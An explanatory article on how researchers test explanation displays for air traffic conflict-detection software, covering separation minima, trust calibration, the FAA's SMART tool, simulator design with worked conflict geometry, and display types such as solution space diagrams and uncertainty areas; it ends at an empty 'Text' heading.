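# Testing explanation displays for air traffic conflict detection: simulators, operator performance and calibrated trust

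## Air traffic conflicts and automated support

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and software can help by warning them when two aircraft are on course to come closer than that. Researchers have begun to add explanation displays, which show why the software gave its output or how sure it is. They test these displays in human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real people do the controller's job with computer-generated traffic. They want to know whether people find problems sooner with the display, and whether people follow the software when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

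Most of this work concerns en-route control, which covers the cruise and much of the climb and descent. Each control centre divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a pair handles all the traffic in a sector. The radar screen shows every aircraft as a symbol with a label giving its callsign, altitude and speed. From these the controller works out which aircraft will come too close to each other, and tells pilots by radio to climb, descend, turn or change speed. The controller also takes calls from aircraft entering the sector and hands over those leaving it, so they always have to divide their attention between looking for conflicts and other tasks.

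### Conflicts and losses of separation

In en-route airspace under radar, the usual separation minima are 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally and 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Some places use other values, and 3 nautical miles is common near airports. Two aircraft need to meet only one of the two minima, so a pair 2 nautical miles apart horizontally is properly separated if one flies 1,000 feet above the other.

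A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and vertical minima at the same time. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet are 60 nautical miles apart on crossing tracks and will pass 3 nautical miles apart in eight minutes if neither changes course. They are already in conflict, although they are still safely separated. If the controller turns one of them in time, the conflict disappears and no loss of separation occurs. The 3 nautical miles is the distance between them at their closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when they are nearest each other.

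Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) describes aircraft as in conflict when they come close enough to make a collision possible, which blurs the distinction between a predicted loss of separation and an actual one. The distinction matters for testing because, in live operations, controllers resolve nearly every conflict before separation is lost, so nobody can observe whether a given warning was correct. In a simulator, researchers can let the same traffic continue without intervention and see which pairs of aircraft would have broken the separation minima.

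### Three kinds of support

Short-term alerts look the least far ahead, typically up to about two minutes. The software extends each aircraft's recent track forward, usually in something close to a straight line, and makes the symbols flash or sounds an alarm if a pair is about to lose separation. For the controller this is a last prompt to act. It names the pair and leaves everything else to the controller, who has little time to read a reason in any case. Alerts of this sort also go off for pairs that the controller has already dealt with, such as a climbing aircraft that will level off 1,000 feet below another, when the software has no record of the altitude at which the climb will stop. (Airliners carry a separate collision avoidance system that warns the pilots.)

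Medium-term conflict detection extends further ahead, to roughly 20 minutes. A straight-line projection isn't useful over that span, so the software predicts each flight's trajectory from its flight plan, the forecast wind and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and descends. It then compares the trajectories pair by pair and lists the pairs that come too close. The earlier warning gives the controller time to turn an aircraft by a few degrees, which may avoid a sharp turn later, or to wait and see whether the conflict resolves without action.

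Predictions become less certain the further ahead the software looks. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 480 knots and the software's figure for its ground speed is wrong by 1 per cent. After two minutes the predicted position is off by 0.16 nautical miles, which hardly matters when the minimum separation is 5. After 20 minutes it is off by 1.6, so two aircraft predicted to pass 6 nautical miles apart could end up in conflict. Climbing aircraft are even harder to predict, because their rate of climb depends on their weight, which software on the ground often has to estimate. A detection aid (any software that predicts whether a conflict is coming) will therefore make mistakes 20 minutes ahead even when it works exactly as designed, and a controller has good reason to ask what a particular warning is based on.

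Resolution advice proposes a manoeuvre to remove a detected conflict. It has no time horizon of its own, but medium-term detection makes it practical by giving controllers time to act on it. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) gave air traffic control officers (ATCOs) a scenario in which the software finds a conflict in a busy sector and proposes a new heading for one aircraft and a new altitude for the other. The software in the experiment by Cartocci and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm to find its proposals. It generates many sets of possible trajectories and scores each set on how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. Then it keeps mostly the better sets, alters and recombines them, and scores again.

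Whether two aircraft will break the separation minima if left alone has one correct answer, which a simulator can determine. There are usually several acceptable ways to separate them, however, and a controller may reject a safe manoeuvre because another suits the rest of the traffic better. Rejecting a suggested manoeuvre is therefore different evidence about trust from rejecting a warning, and a display that helps controllers assess warnings may not help them assess advice. Much of the research with controllers concerns advice, so its findings may not apply to detection.

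### Explainability and transparency

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has published guidance on machine learning in aviation, defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on "how an AI application produces its results". The definition, quoted by both Fennedy et al. and Cartocci et al., also requires the information to have an appropriate level of detail and to come at an appropriate time. For a controller, the timing requirement is as demanding as the one on detail, because a full explanation of a warning is of no use if reading it takes longer than solving the problem.

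EASA also distinguishes operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for those who design and audit it. Explanation displays for controllers are a form of operational explainability.

Transparency is how far a system's inner workings are open to inspection. Fennedy and colleagues use a conflict detection tool to show that a system can be transparent without being explainable, or explainable without being transparent. If the full workings of the tool's neural network are published, the tool is transparent, but no controller will understand it. If the tool displays "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" while its algorithm stays secret, Fennedy and colleagues count it as explainable but not transparent.

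The message in that example explains the conflict in terms a controller can check against the radar picture, but it doesn't explain how the software reached its prediction, which is what EASA asks for. If the prediction depends on a doubtful rate of climb, a controller who reads only that the paths converge has no way of knowing. "Explanation" can therefore mean either the reasons these aircraft will come too close or the reasons to believe or doubt the prediction.

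Researchers and regulators define transparency and explainability differently. In a passage that Cartocci and colleagues quote, EASA treats explainability as one of three elements of transparency, along with traceability and openness about a system's limitations. Cartocci and colleagues instead reserve transparency for systems that people can inspect and understand directly, such as a set of rules or a decision tree, and use explainability for displays added afterwards to an opaque model. In some experiments, "transparency" means the amount of explanation on the screen.

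Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they would want explanations of resolution advice, and discussed 11 possible reasons for wanting one. All eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Interest was lowest when the advice matched what the controller already had in mind. Interviews with eight people about an imagined system are weak evidence. But if controllers look for reasons only when they disagree with the software, an explanation will do little about the mistakes that controller and software share.

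### Trust, reliance and the limits of accuracy

Trust is a person's attitude towards the software, and reliance is acting on its output or on the absence of an alert. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the software is, both overall and from case to case.

Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An overloaded controller may act on warnings from an aid he distrusts because he has no time to check them. A controller who trusts the aid may never need it because she finds the conflicts first.

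After a month of correct warnings, a controller might trust the aid too much and stop comparing climbing aircraft with the traffic above them. The controller would then miss the one pair for which the aid gave no warning because it used the wrong rate of climb. Repeated warnings about pairs that then pass 10 nautical miles apart might instead leave a controller with too little trust, so that they dismiss the next warning, which is correct, and return to it only when the short-term alert sounds.

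The number of conflicts missed depends on the controller's behaviour as well as the detection aid's accuracy, and the aid can change that behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a controller working alone finds 97 of every 100 conflicts in good time and an aid finds 95. If the controller keeps searching exactly as before, and the misses of the two are unrelated, fewer than one conflict in 100 will be missed by both. If the controller leaves the search to the aid, five will be missed, compared with three if there were no aid.

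A second complication is that conflicts are rare, so even an accurate aid can give mostly false alarms. Suppose an aid judges 95 per cent of conflicts and 95 per cent of safe pairs correctly, and 10 pairs in 1,000 are conflicts. It will flag nine or ten of the conflicts and about 50 safe pairs, so roughly five warnings in six will be false alarms. An operator might well begin to ignore the warnings, even though the aid is 95 per cent accurate.

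An explanation display affects how controllers respond to warnings. A good explanation may help a controller see that a warning rests on a bad assumption, but it may also make a wrong warning more convincing. Testing the model on recorded traffic cannot show which of these happens, because no controller takes part.

Findings so far are mixed, so the effect of explanations on controllers cannot be predicted without testing. Fennedy and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that controllers in two studies preferred a "black box" version with no explanation. Cartocci and colleagues tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training, and found that a visual explanation lowered mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the software. Their experiment, too, concerned resolution advice. Controllers can also be comfortable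 with a display and want to use it, yet fail to catch the software's mistakes.

### The FAA's SMART tool

Public argument about AI in air traffic control in late 2026 has centred on a tool for managing congestion rather than detecting conflicts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around three Washington-area airports on 21 September. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will build up. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers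 decide whether to adopt them.

SMART's users are traffic managers, who plan flows across the whole airspace. The head of Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART, stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that controllers would still keep aircraft separated, and the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the same. The fact sheet's use of the word "conflicts" can still be confusing. It says SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur", but it also describes "operational conflicts", which are clashes between plans that come to light while a flight is still at the gate.

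Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made the distinction even less clear before the FAA had chosen a supplier. In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, he describes a controller who gets a notice and removes a conflict up to two hours ahead. Over two hours, the 1 per cent speed error from the earlier example produces a position error of 9.6 nautical miles, nearly twice the horizontal minimum. A forecast this imprecise can still help to reduce traffic on a crowded route, but it can seldom establish that two particular aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other.

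On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. Three days later a communications failure halted departures across the country, and people suspected the new software. Officials denied any link from the start. By early December Duffy was blaming a contractor's faulty router configuration, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

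The FAA credits SMART with rerouting 180 flights and saving each an average of 10 minutes, but these figures don't measure how often managers accept poor recommendations or reject good ones. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, warned against trusting the tool too much before it has repeatedly been shown to work (Ortutay and Funk, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). The controllers' union says it had no part in designing or testing SMART (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA which data it had used to validate SMART, and the agency said it would reply to them directly (CNA, *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*).

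## Building a simulated conflict detection task

Every detection experiment begins with a script that gives each aircraft a starting position, heading, speed and altitude. *Impact of Spatial Orientation Ability on Air Traffic Conflict Detection*, for instance, used a flight plan file for each trial and placed the conflicts by fixed geometric rules. Because the script fixes the traffic, researchers can work out before the session which pairs of aircraft will lose separation, and when, if nobody intervenes.

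### Calculating the right answer

For two aircraft at the same level, each flying straight at a constant speed, the calculation is short. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and let v be B's velocity minus A's. After t minutes, B's position relative to A is r + vt. Squaring that distance and setting its rate of change to zero gives the time to closest approach:

t* = −(r·v) / (v·v)

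The miss distance, or how far apart the aircraft are at that moment, is |r + v t*|. The dot is the scalar product, which is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward ones. A negative t* means the aircraft have already passed their closest point. If both fly at the same speed in the same direction, v is zero and the distance between them never changes.

Suppose A starts at (0, 0) and flies east, while B starts 40 nautical miles east and 36 south of it, at (40, −36), and flies north. Both cover 8 nautical miles a minute, or 480 knots. Then r is (40, −36) and v is (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). Since r·v is −320 − 288 = −608 and v·v is 128, closest approach comes after 608/128 = 4.75 minutes. B is then 2 miles east and 2 miles north of A, so the miss distance is about 2.8 miles and the pair is in conflict.

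The aircraft lose separation before their closest approach. They move relative to each other at √128, or about 11.3, miles a minute, and they are less than 5 miles apart for the last √(25 − 8), or about 4.1, miles of relative travel before closest approach. That takes 0.36 minutes, so the loss of separation begins at about 4.4 minutes. This is the time that matters for scoring. A participant who reports the conflict after two minutes has about 2.4 minutes to turn one of the aircraft before separation is lost.

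### What makes a conflict hard to spot

The simplest way to adjust difficulty is to change the miss distance. In *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026) showed 48 students one pair of aircraft at a time, always at the same level and crossing at right angles. In the easy blocks, conflicts had miss distances of 0 to 1 mile and safe pairs 9 to 10 miles. In the hard blocks, conflicts had miss distances of 2.5 to 3.5 miles and safe pairs 6.5 to 7.5 miles. From the easy to the hard blocks, accuracy fell from 87 to 72 per cent and the average response time rose from 2.87 to 3.19 seconds.

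Crossing angle affects how close two aircraft come. When one aircraft passes the point where the tracks cross, the other is still some distance short of it. Observers can picture this gap most easily, but the aircraft come closer than that. At equal speeds, the miss distance is the gap multiplied by the cosine of half the crossing angle. In the worked example, A is 4 miles short of the crossing point when B passes through it, and the two come within 2.8 miles of each other. The table shows the effect of the angle for aircraft flying at 480 knots.

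| Angle between the two headings | Miss distance when the gap is 6 miles | Time spent within 5 miles on a direct collision course |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5.8 miles (safe) | 2 min 25 s |
| 90° | 4.2 miles (conflict) | 53 s |
| 150° | 1.6 miles (conflict) | 39 s |

Experiments have given conflicting results on which convergence angle people find hardest. Eisma, Looijestijn and de Winter (2020), in *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects*, had 35 students and recent graduates watch two dots converge and hold down the spacebar for as long as they expected a collision. Participants performed best at 30 degrees and worst at 100 degrees. When the dots were going to miss, the share of participants wrongly expecting a collision peaked at 30 per cent at 30 degrees and 56 per cent at 100 degrees. But in two earlier studies they review, one with students and one with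 licensed and trainee controllers, small angles produced the most false alarms. In another, with 556 flight school applicants, right angles gave the quickest and most accurate answers.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of a conflict. The dots had no protected zone around them, so participants only had to judge whether they would touch. With a 5-mile limit, position errors matter more at small angles. Misjudging the gap by 1 mile shifts the miss distance by 0.97 miles at 30 degrees but by only 0.26 miles at 150 degrees. Someone unsure of the positions therefore has good reason to answer "conflict" more often when the angle is small. Until the disagreement is resolved, it is safest to use the same angles with every display under test.

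If both aircraft fly at the same speed, participants can detect a conflict just by comparing each aircraft's distance from the crossing point. To prevent this, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visual Feedback*, always flew one aircraft at 245 knots and the other at between 200 and 290. An aircraft at 290 knots covers 20 miles in the time that one at 245 knots covers 17, so the two will not collide if they start at equal distances from the crossing point. Boag and colleagues also balanced how often the faster aircraft crossed first, so that participants could not learn a rule about which aircraft would do so.

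When an aircraft is climbing, the participant has to estimate both where it will be and how high, for the same moment. In the worked example, the aircraft are within 5 miles of each other from about 4.4 to 5.1 minutes. Suppose A is level at 35,000 feet and B climbs from 30,000 feet, with the same ground speed. If B climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it is only 250 feet below A when the two are closest, and they lose separation. They stay separated if B climbs at 750 feet a minute, because it is still more than 1,000 feet below A when the 5-mile period ends. They also stay separated at 1,400 feet a minute, because B is already more than 1,000 feet above A when that period begins.

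None of the student tasks described so far includes climbs. That is reasonable for studying spatial judgement on a flat screen, but climbs are especially hard for ground software to predict, so these tasks omit the warnings that a controller would most want explained.

Participants who see one pair of aircraft at a time know where to look, but those who see a full sector must also search for conflicts. Twenty-two aircraft form 231 pairs, although altitude differences rule out many at a glance. A participant who misses a conflict in a full sector may have misjudged the pair or never compared the two aircraft. An aid that highlights the pair would solve the second problem without any explanation, so a study using isolated pairs may understate the value of a plain warning.

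### When the answer becomes a probability

Moving B three miles north, to (40, −33), makes the miss distance 4.95 miles, which is a conflict according to the formula. If B then flies 1 per cent faster than scripted, the miss distance rises to 5.2 miles and the pair is safe. If B's speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, about 58 runs in 100 will end in a loss of separation. The original pair will lose separation in practically every run, because B would have to fly more than 8 per cent faster to avoid it.

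Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy build this kind of calculation into a detection aid in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*. Their software repeats each prediction many times, varying the wind, the aircraft's speeds and the delay before pilots respond to an instruction. It then calculates the share of runs in which the protected zones around the two aircraft overlap. A share above 90 per cent appears in red, 40 to 90 per cent in orange and anything lower in green. Nöhren and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-offs are working assumptions. On this scale, the pair with the 58 per cent risk would be orange.

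Researchers who add such variation have to decide what counts as a correct answer. If the orange pair passes safely, a participant who called it a conflict was wrong about the outcome, even though "conflict" was the better answer given the information available. Scoring by outcome then penalises good judgement and makes a sound detection aid look worse than it is. Scoring by probability avoids this, but requires a cut-off and a believable model of how far real flights deviate from predictions.

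Most student tasks avoid the problem by leaving out pairs near the limit. Boag and colleagues used no miss distances between 3.5 and 6.5 miles, and the experiment with unequal speeds used only 0 and 7 miles. Every pair then has a clear answer, which suits a study of perception. It suits a study of explanations less well, because showing how sure the software is adds little when every case is clear-cut. A task for testing that kind of display needs some pairs near the limit, preferably scored separately.

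Licensed controllers are also harder to test because they are trained to act without waiting for a predicted breach. Trainees at NATS, the main air traffic control provider in the United Kingdom, learn to arrange traffic so that separation will hold without further instructions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the basis of all the technique taught on the course. A controller might therefore want to act on a pair that will pass 6 miles apart. If the only answers are "conflict" and "no conflict", that caution looks like a false alarm. The instructions have to make clear whether participants should report that two aircraft will lose separation or that they would intervene.

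### Simulators, from two dots to a digital twin

The simplest tasks give the researcher the most control. Boag and colleagues collected 1,600 responses from each student in a single two-hour session, enough to measure small differences within one person. Eisma, Looijestijn and de Winter published the starting coordinates and headings for their dots experiment in pixels, so another laboratory can rebuild the task exactly. But participants in these tasks have no sector to manage, and smooth movement can make the task unrealistically easy. Radar displays update in jumps, and participants in the dots experiment did worse when the dots jumped forward twice a second than when they glided.

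Raphaël Tuor, of the Human-IST Institute, designed a simplified simulator specifically for conflict detection with explanations. *Designing Explanations for AI-driven Trajectory Predictions*, Tuor's paper on the prototype, says that researchers can set the difficulty of the task and compare different ways of drawing the explanation. The explanations use temporal probability density fields, which show how likely an aircraft is to be at each spot in an area at a given time. The paper outlines a first study of controllers' trust, satisfaction, performance and willingness to adopt the tool, but doesn't report results.

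Adjustable difficulty is useful because even an excellent display can add almost nothing if participants already find 99 per cent of the conflicts unaided. In the experiment with unequal speeds, Eisma and colleagues used pilot tests to choose 7 miles for the safe pairs, aiming for scores above chance but short of perfect. Participants without the display under test found 79 per cent of the conflicts, which was within the intended range. The same setting might well be too easy for licensed controllers, so each new group needs its own pilot test.

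SectorX is a medium-fidelity research simulator whose radar screen and tools are modelled on those of the Maastricht control centre. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes its use in the MAHALO project. In the project's main experiment, software found the conflicts and controllers responded to its resolution advice. The researchers wrote six scenarios for a made-up sector 100 miles across, with up to 22 aircraft at a time. Each scenario contained one conflict, between two aircraft at the same level with a miss distance of 0, so that the geometry wouldn't favour one solution over another.

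Including one conflict in every run makes sense for testing advice, but a detection study on SectorX would need different scripts. Controllers who notice the pattern only have to find the conflict, not decide whether one exists. A miss distance of 0 also falls in the range that Boag and colleagues used for their easy trials.

The control-room simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation school, is closer to the job. Controllers sit at a working position much like the ones they know, so their scanning and planning habits are more likely to carry over. But researchers must book the room and the controllers, and can run far fewer trials. *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that a project held user tests at the school on resolving conflicts and on how delays spread, neither of which is a detection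 task.

BlueSky, an open-source simulator from Delft University of Technology, is easy to share. Its scenarios are text files of timed commands, and anyone can inspect or change the code, including the built-in methods for detecting and resolving conflicts. Researchers have mostly used it to run automated methods on large amounts of traffic. A team testing controllers would still need to add the explanation display, a way to record answers and probably a more realistic working position.

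NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built BluebirdDT, a digital twin (software replica) of UK airspace that can draw on real operational data. Carvell and colleagues used it to recreate the simulator exercises from NATS's basic training course, with about 30 for practice and a hidden set for assessment. They argue that academic work has simplified air traffic control so much that researchers and controllers are no longer dealing with the same task. Their framework also simplifies the task, since it leaves out radio communication, but instructors and working controllers helped decide what could be left out.

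*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same twin to check the plans of a software agent that controls traffic itself. The twin runs each plan forward under normal conditions, with varied wind, with slow pilot responses and with 15 minutes of lost communication. Neither project tested a detection aid on controllers, but rerunning the traffic would be useful in any test that lets participants turn aircraft. To check whether a warning was correct, a researcher could save a copy of the traffic when the warning appeared and run it forward without the controller's instruction, repeating the run many times if the wind is uncertain.

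This kind of realism can make results harder for others to replicate. NATS's exercises are proprietary, so Carvell and colleagues can't publish them, but they plan to release an open set of equivalent scenarios.

### Rotated scenarios, faster clocks and silent radios

Rotating a scenario by 90 degrees and changing the callsigns makes it look like different traffic, while every distance and time stays the same. Researchers can then show a controller the same conflict with several displays and rule out geometry as the cause of any difference in the results. Westin and colleagues made their sector roughly octagonal for this purpose. Disguising the repeats mattered a good deal in the main experiment, because each controller saw only two basic scenarios, with conflict angles of 68 and 134 degrees, nine times each.

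Rotating the sector prevents controllers from using their local knowledge of its routes and where trouble usually arises. An explanation may therefore seem more useful in the simulation than in a controller's own sector, where they already know the reason. Rotation can also affect how people look at the screen. In the dots experiment, when participants gave most of their attention to one dot, that dot was moving horizontally or downwards. Spreading the rotations evenly across the displays prevents this tendency from favouring one display.

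Running the simulation faster than real time is useful because real conflicts are rare and controllers' hours are expensive. The SectorX scenarios ran at double speed, fitting five minutes of traffic into two and a half. In a workshop beforehand, 14 experts and controllers judged these short runs acceptable. That gives some support for using double speed to test advice on a single conflict, but it biases tests of explanation displays against text, because aircraft move twice as fast while people read at the same speed. Reading a text explanation for ten seconds takes up 20 seconds of traffic time, during which an aircraft at 480 knots covers 2.7 nautical miles. A wordy display could therefore perform worse than a simple symbol at double speed but do well at normal speed. Short runs also leave out the long quiet stretches in which a controller might stop searching for conflicts and rely on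 the aid.

Simulated tasks most often leave out radio work. In SectorX, instructions went to the aircraft by datalink, a text connection, so nobody had to speak. Boag and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how a second task can affect detection. Their students also had to watch for aircraft with certain speeds and press a different key for them. When the rule changed from spotting a final digit to subtracting one speed from the other, conflict decisions slowed from 2.71 to 3.35 seconds, twice the delay that the harder miss distances caused, though accuracy hardly changed. Radio calls differ from arithmetic but also compete for attention, and a controller listening to a pilot may not look at an explanation until the call is over.

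NATS's training simulator keeps radio communication by having staff known as pseudo-pilots play the crews and answer by voice. This requires extra people in every session and weakens experimental control, because a slow reply or misheard instruction changes when an aircraft turns. If participants only report conflicts, recorded calls played at fixed times could be a workable compromise. Every participant would have to answer the same calls and would see identical traffic.

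## What explanation displays show

In the worked example, A is flying east and B is flying north, and they are due to pass 2.8 miles apart in 4.75 minutes. A plain warning names only the two aircraft. The controller might also want to know why the software predicts a loss of separation, why it proposes turning A and not B, what would happen if A slowed down instead, or how certain the prediction is. Most displays answer one or two of these questions, usually by drawing some aspect of the traffic. Few show how the software reached its output.

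### Traffic information and model explanations

*Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes domain transparency from agent transparency. Domain transparency shows the constraints that the traffic places on any solution, such as the headings that would bring two aircraft too close. Agent transparency gives the software's reason for choosing one solution over another.

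A rough test of whether a display explains the detection aid or only shows traffic information is whether someone could draw it with the aid switched off. The closest point of approach between two aircraft follows from their positions and velocities, so displaying it adds traffic information without explaining the aid. The display may still be very useful, since a controller can check a warning against it. But if participants find conflicts sooner with it, that doesn't show that explaining the model helped, because the geometry alone may have helped them, and they might have done as well with the display but no detection aid.

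A model explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the software computed. The earlier message about converging flight paths could be right about the traffic and still be unfaithful if the software issued the warning because of a wrong rate of climb.

### The solution space diagram

For one selected aircraft, the solution space diagram shows the available headings and speeds and marks those that lead to a conflict. As Nunes and colleagues describe it, the software first finds every direction of relative motion that would bring the selected aircraft too close to another aircraft. These directions form a wedge. The software shifts the wedge by the other aircraft's velocity, so that it applies to the selected aircraft's own heading and speed, and then removes speeds the selected aircraft can't fly, which leaves a ring with the conflicting headings and speeds marked as a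 slice.

A and B start 53.8 miles apart. Seen from A, a circle with a 5-mile radius around B extends 5.3 degrees to either side of the line joining them, because the sine of that angle is 5/53.8. A's motion relative to B is 3 degrees off the line, so A's present velocity lies in the forbidden slice. At 480 knots, A can leave the slice by turning right about 5 degrees, which takes it behind B, or left about 17 degrees, which takes it in front. On its present heading, it would have to slow to about 443 knots. The controller can read all this off the diagram and use it to answer "what if" questions about any heading or speed and "why not" questions about the forbidden ones.

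The diagram leaves out altitude, so it can't show that a climb would also solve the problem. It also covers only the next step and doesn't show when A should turn back towards its route. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares the diagram with two related displays. One marks the stretches of a planned track where a conflict would occur. The other, the travel space representation, shows where the controller could place a single extra waypoint and still bring the aircraft back to its route without a conflict. In 2024, the Maastricht control centre introduced a resolution tool based on the same velocity principle as the solution space diagram.

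All three are traffic information, even when they appear beside a machine's advice. Nunes and colleagues tried to bring the diagram closer to the model by using it as the input to a neural network, which proposes a change of heading from a picture of 128 by 64 pixels. The controller and the network then have much the same information, although the researchers cropped the picture to its top half because the rest didn't improve performance. The shared picture still doesn't show which parts of it affected the output, or why the network proposed a turn of 10 degrees rather than 20.

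Zou and colleagues' route planner searches the conflict-free regions of the solution space directly, so a drawing of those regions would accurately show that part of the computation. The drawing wouldn't explain the choice between two safe routes, which depends on the delay each one causes. The fastest version of the planner takes an average of 3.69 milliseconds per route in a Dutch sector, so a controller could try an alternative and see the result at once. Zou and colleagues did not test whether controllers understand the planner. In the MAHALO project, Westin and colleagues showed controllers the solution space diagram with resolution advice.

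### Heatmaps of trajectories an optimiser has tried

A heatmap comes closer to explaining the model because it shows what the software tried before producing an answer. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a genetic algorithm that proposes resolutions. As in the software described earlier, each candidate is a complete set of trajectories, and the algorithm scores and recombines the candidates.

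To draw the map, the software blurs each trajectory into a band with a Gaussian kernel (a bell curve that is highest on the line and fades to either side). It then adds the bands together, so the total is high where many trajectories run close together. Contours around the totals mark possible solutions in green and conflicting trajectories in red. In Hurter and colleagues' example, one aircraft can keep to its route or turn left, while two others have to turn left. The point where green changes to red shows how long the controller can wait before turning each aircraft.

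The smoothing makes the map readable, but it can colour places that the algorithm never tested. Suppose two conflict-free trajectories run side by side, 4 miles apart, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 2 miles. Each trajectory contributes 1 on its own line, 0.61 at 2 miles and 0.14 at 4. The total is 1.14 along either trajectory and 1.21 halfway between them, so the map is greenest where no candidate went. If a third aircraft is due to fly through that gap, the map wrongly shows the gap as conflict-free.

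Adding up the candidates loses information too. In a given candidate, aircraft A's trajectory may be safe only because aircraft B turned, so a controller who picks a green route for each aircraft separately could create a conflict. The algorithm also builds mostly on its better candidates, so the density partly reflects where it searched most, and an uncoloured area may be one it hardly explored.

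The heatmap therefore records the search fairly faithfully, but it is a weaker guide to why one solution was chosen, because it shows none of the scores. Hurter and colleagues' storyboard display partly addresses this. It steps through the proposed instructions in order, can show a less efficient alternative, and shows what the controller would have to do after waiting as long as possible. Controllers preferred the baseline display, the "black box", which gives no explanation but shows the proposed routes with numbered instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. They could use this traffic information to check the advice.

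### Conflict areas and probability density fields

Uncertainty displays show how certain a prediction is. The detection aid by Nöhren and colleagues repeats each prediction with varied wind, speeds and pilot delays. It surrounds every predicted position with an ellipsoid, a flattened ball. The basic horizontal radius is 2.5 miles, so two ellipsoids touch when the aircraft are 5 miles apart. For each colour band, from green to red, the display draws the smallest convex outline around the ellipsoids involved. A separate window plots altitude against time and marks the conflict with a single red bar instead of the colour bands.

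The percentage behind each colour is the share of runs in which the ellipsoids overlap, which is not quite the probability of a loss of separation. For heavy aircraft, the software makes the ellipsoids half as large again to allow for wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft, so two heavy aircraft can count as a conflict at 7.5 miles. The software can also miss a real loss of separation. Two aircraft 4 miles apart horizontally and 1,600 feet apart vertically are inside both limits that Nöhren and colleagues used, 5 miles and 2,000 feet. But ellipsoids of the basic size overlap only when the squares of the two distances, each divided by its limit, add up to less than 1, and here (4/5)² + (1,600/2,000)² is 1.28. The colour accurately shows the algorithm's result, but a controller would be wrong to read red as "at least 90 per cent likely to lose separation".

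Users also reported waiting more than 10 seconds for the areas to update. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 1.3 miles in 10 seconds, so after a turn the display would briefly be out of date.

The probability density fields in Raphaël Tuor's prototype show where one aircraft is likely to be at a given time. One way to build such a field is to run many predictions to that time and count how often the aircraft ends up in each small area. Overlapping fields do not necessarily mean that a conflict is likely. If the same wind pushes two aircraft 5 miles east in some runs and 5 miles west in others, their fields will spread and overlap, even if the aircraft stay 8 miles apart in every run. To show how likely a conflict is, the software has to compare the two aircraft's positions within each run, as Nöhren and colleagues' aid does.

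### Highlighting relevant aircraft

A much simpler way to explain a decision is to mark the other aircraft that affected it. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, did this for two software agents that control simulated traffic themselves. Selecting an aircraft puts coloured circles around the traffic that constrains it. For Hawk, the rule-based agent, this is any aircraft that risks losing separation with the selected one. The other agent, Falcon, starts from the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the traffic relevant to it, adds the aircraft relevant to that traffic, and optimises the plans of the whole group together. Magenta lines show the resulting plans.

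Falcon's circles are faithful in that they mark the group it optimised, but they don't show how much each aircraft mattered. Controllers who watched the agents and commented aloud could still spot a mistake from the circles. Hawk had marked a pair in which the faster aircraft was catching up at 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. The controllers thought the slower aircraft had never been relevant and that Hawk was too cautious. Similar circles might help a controller dismiss a false alarm from a detection aid. However, Procter and colleagues report preliminary comments on agents that issue instructions, and no measurements of detection.

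Controllers can also supply an explanation for Hawk's behaviour that the software doesn't contain. Hawk makes no plan beyond its next instruction, but the display lists its past instructions, and controllers can judge from the list whether its behaviour looks planned. A controller who concludes that it does may wrongly expect Hawk to continue with a plan. Falcon does make plans and displays them, and one comment was that they were a lot to interpret.

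### Text

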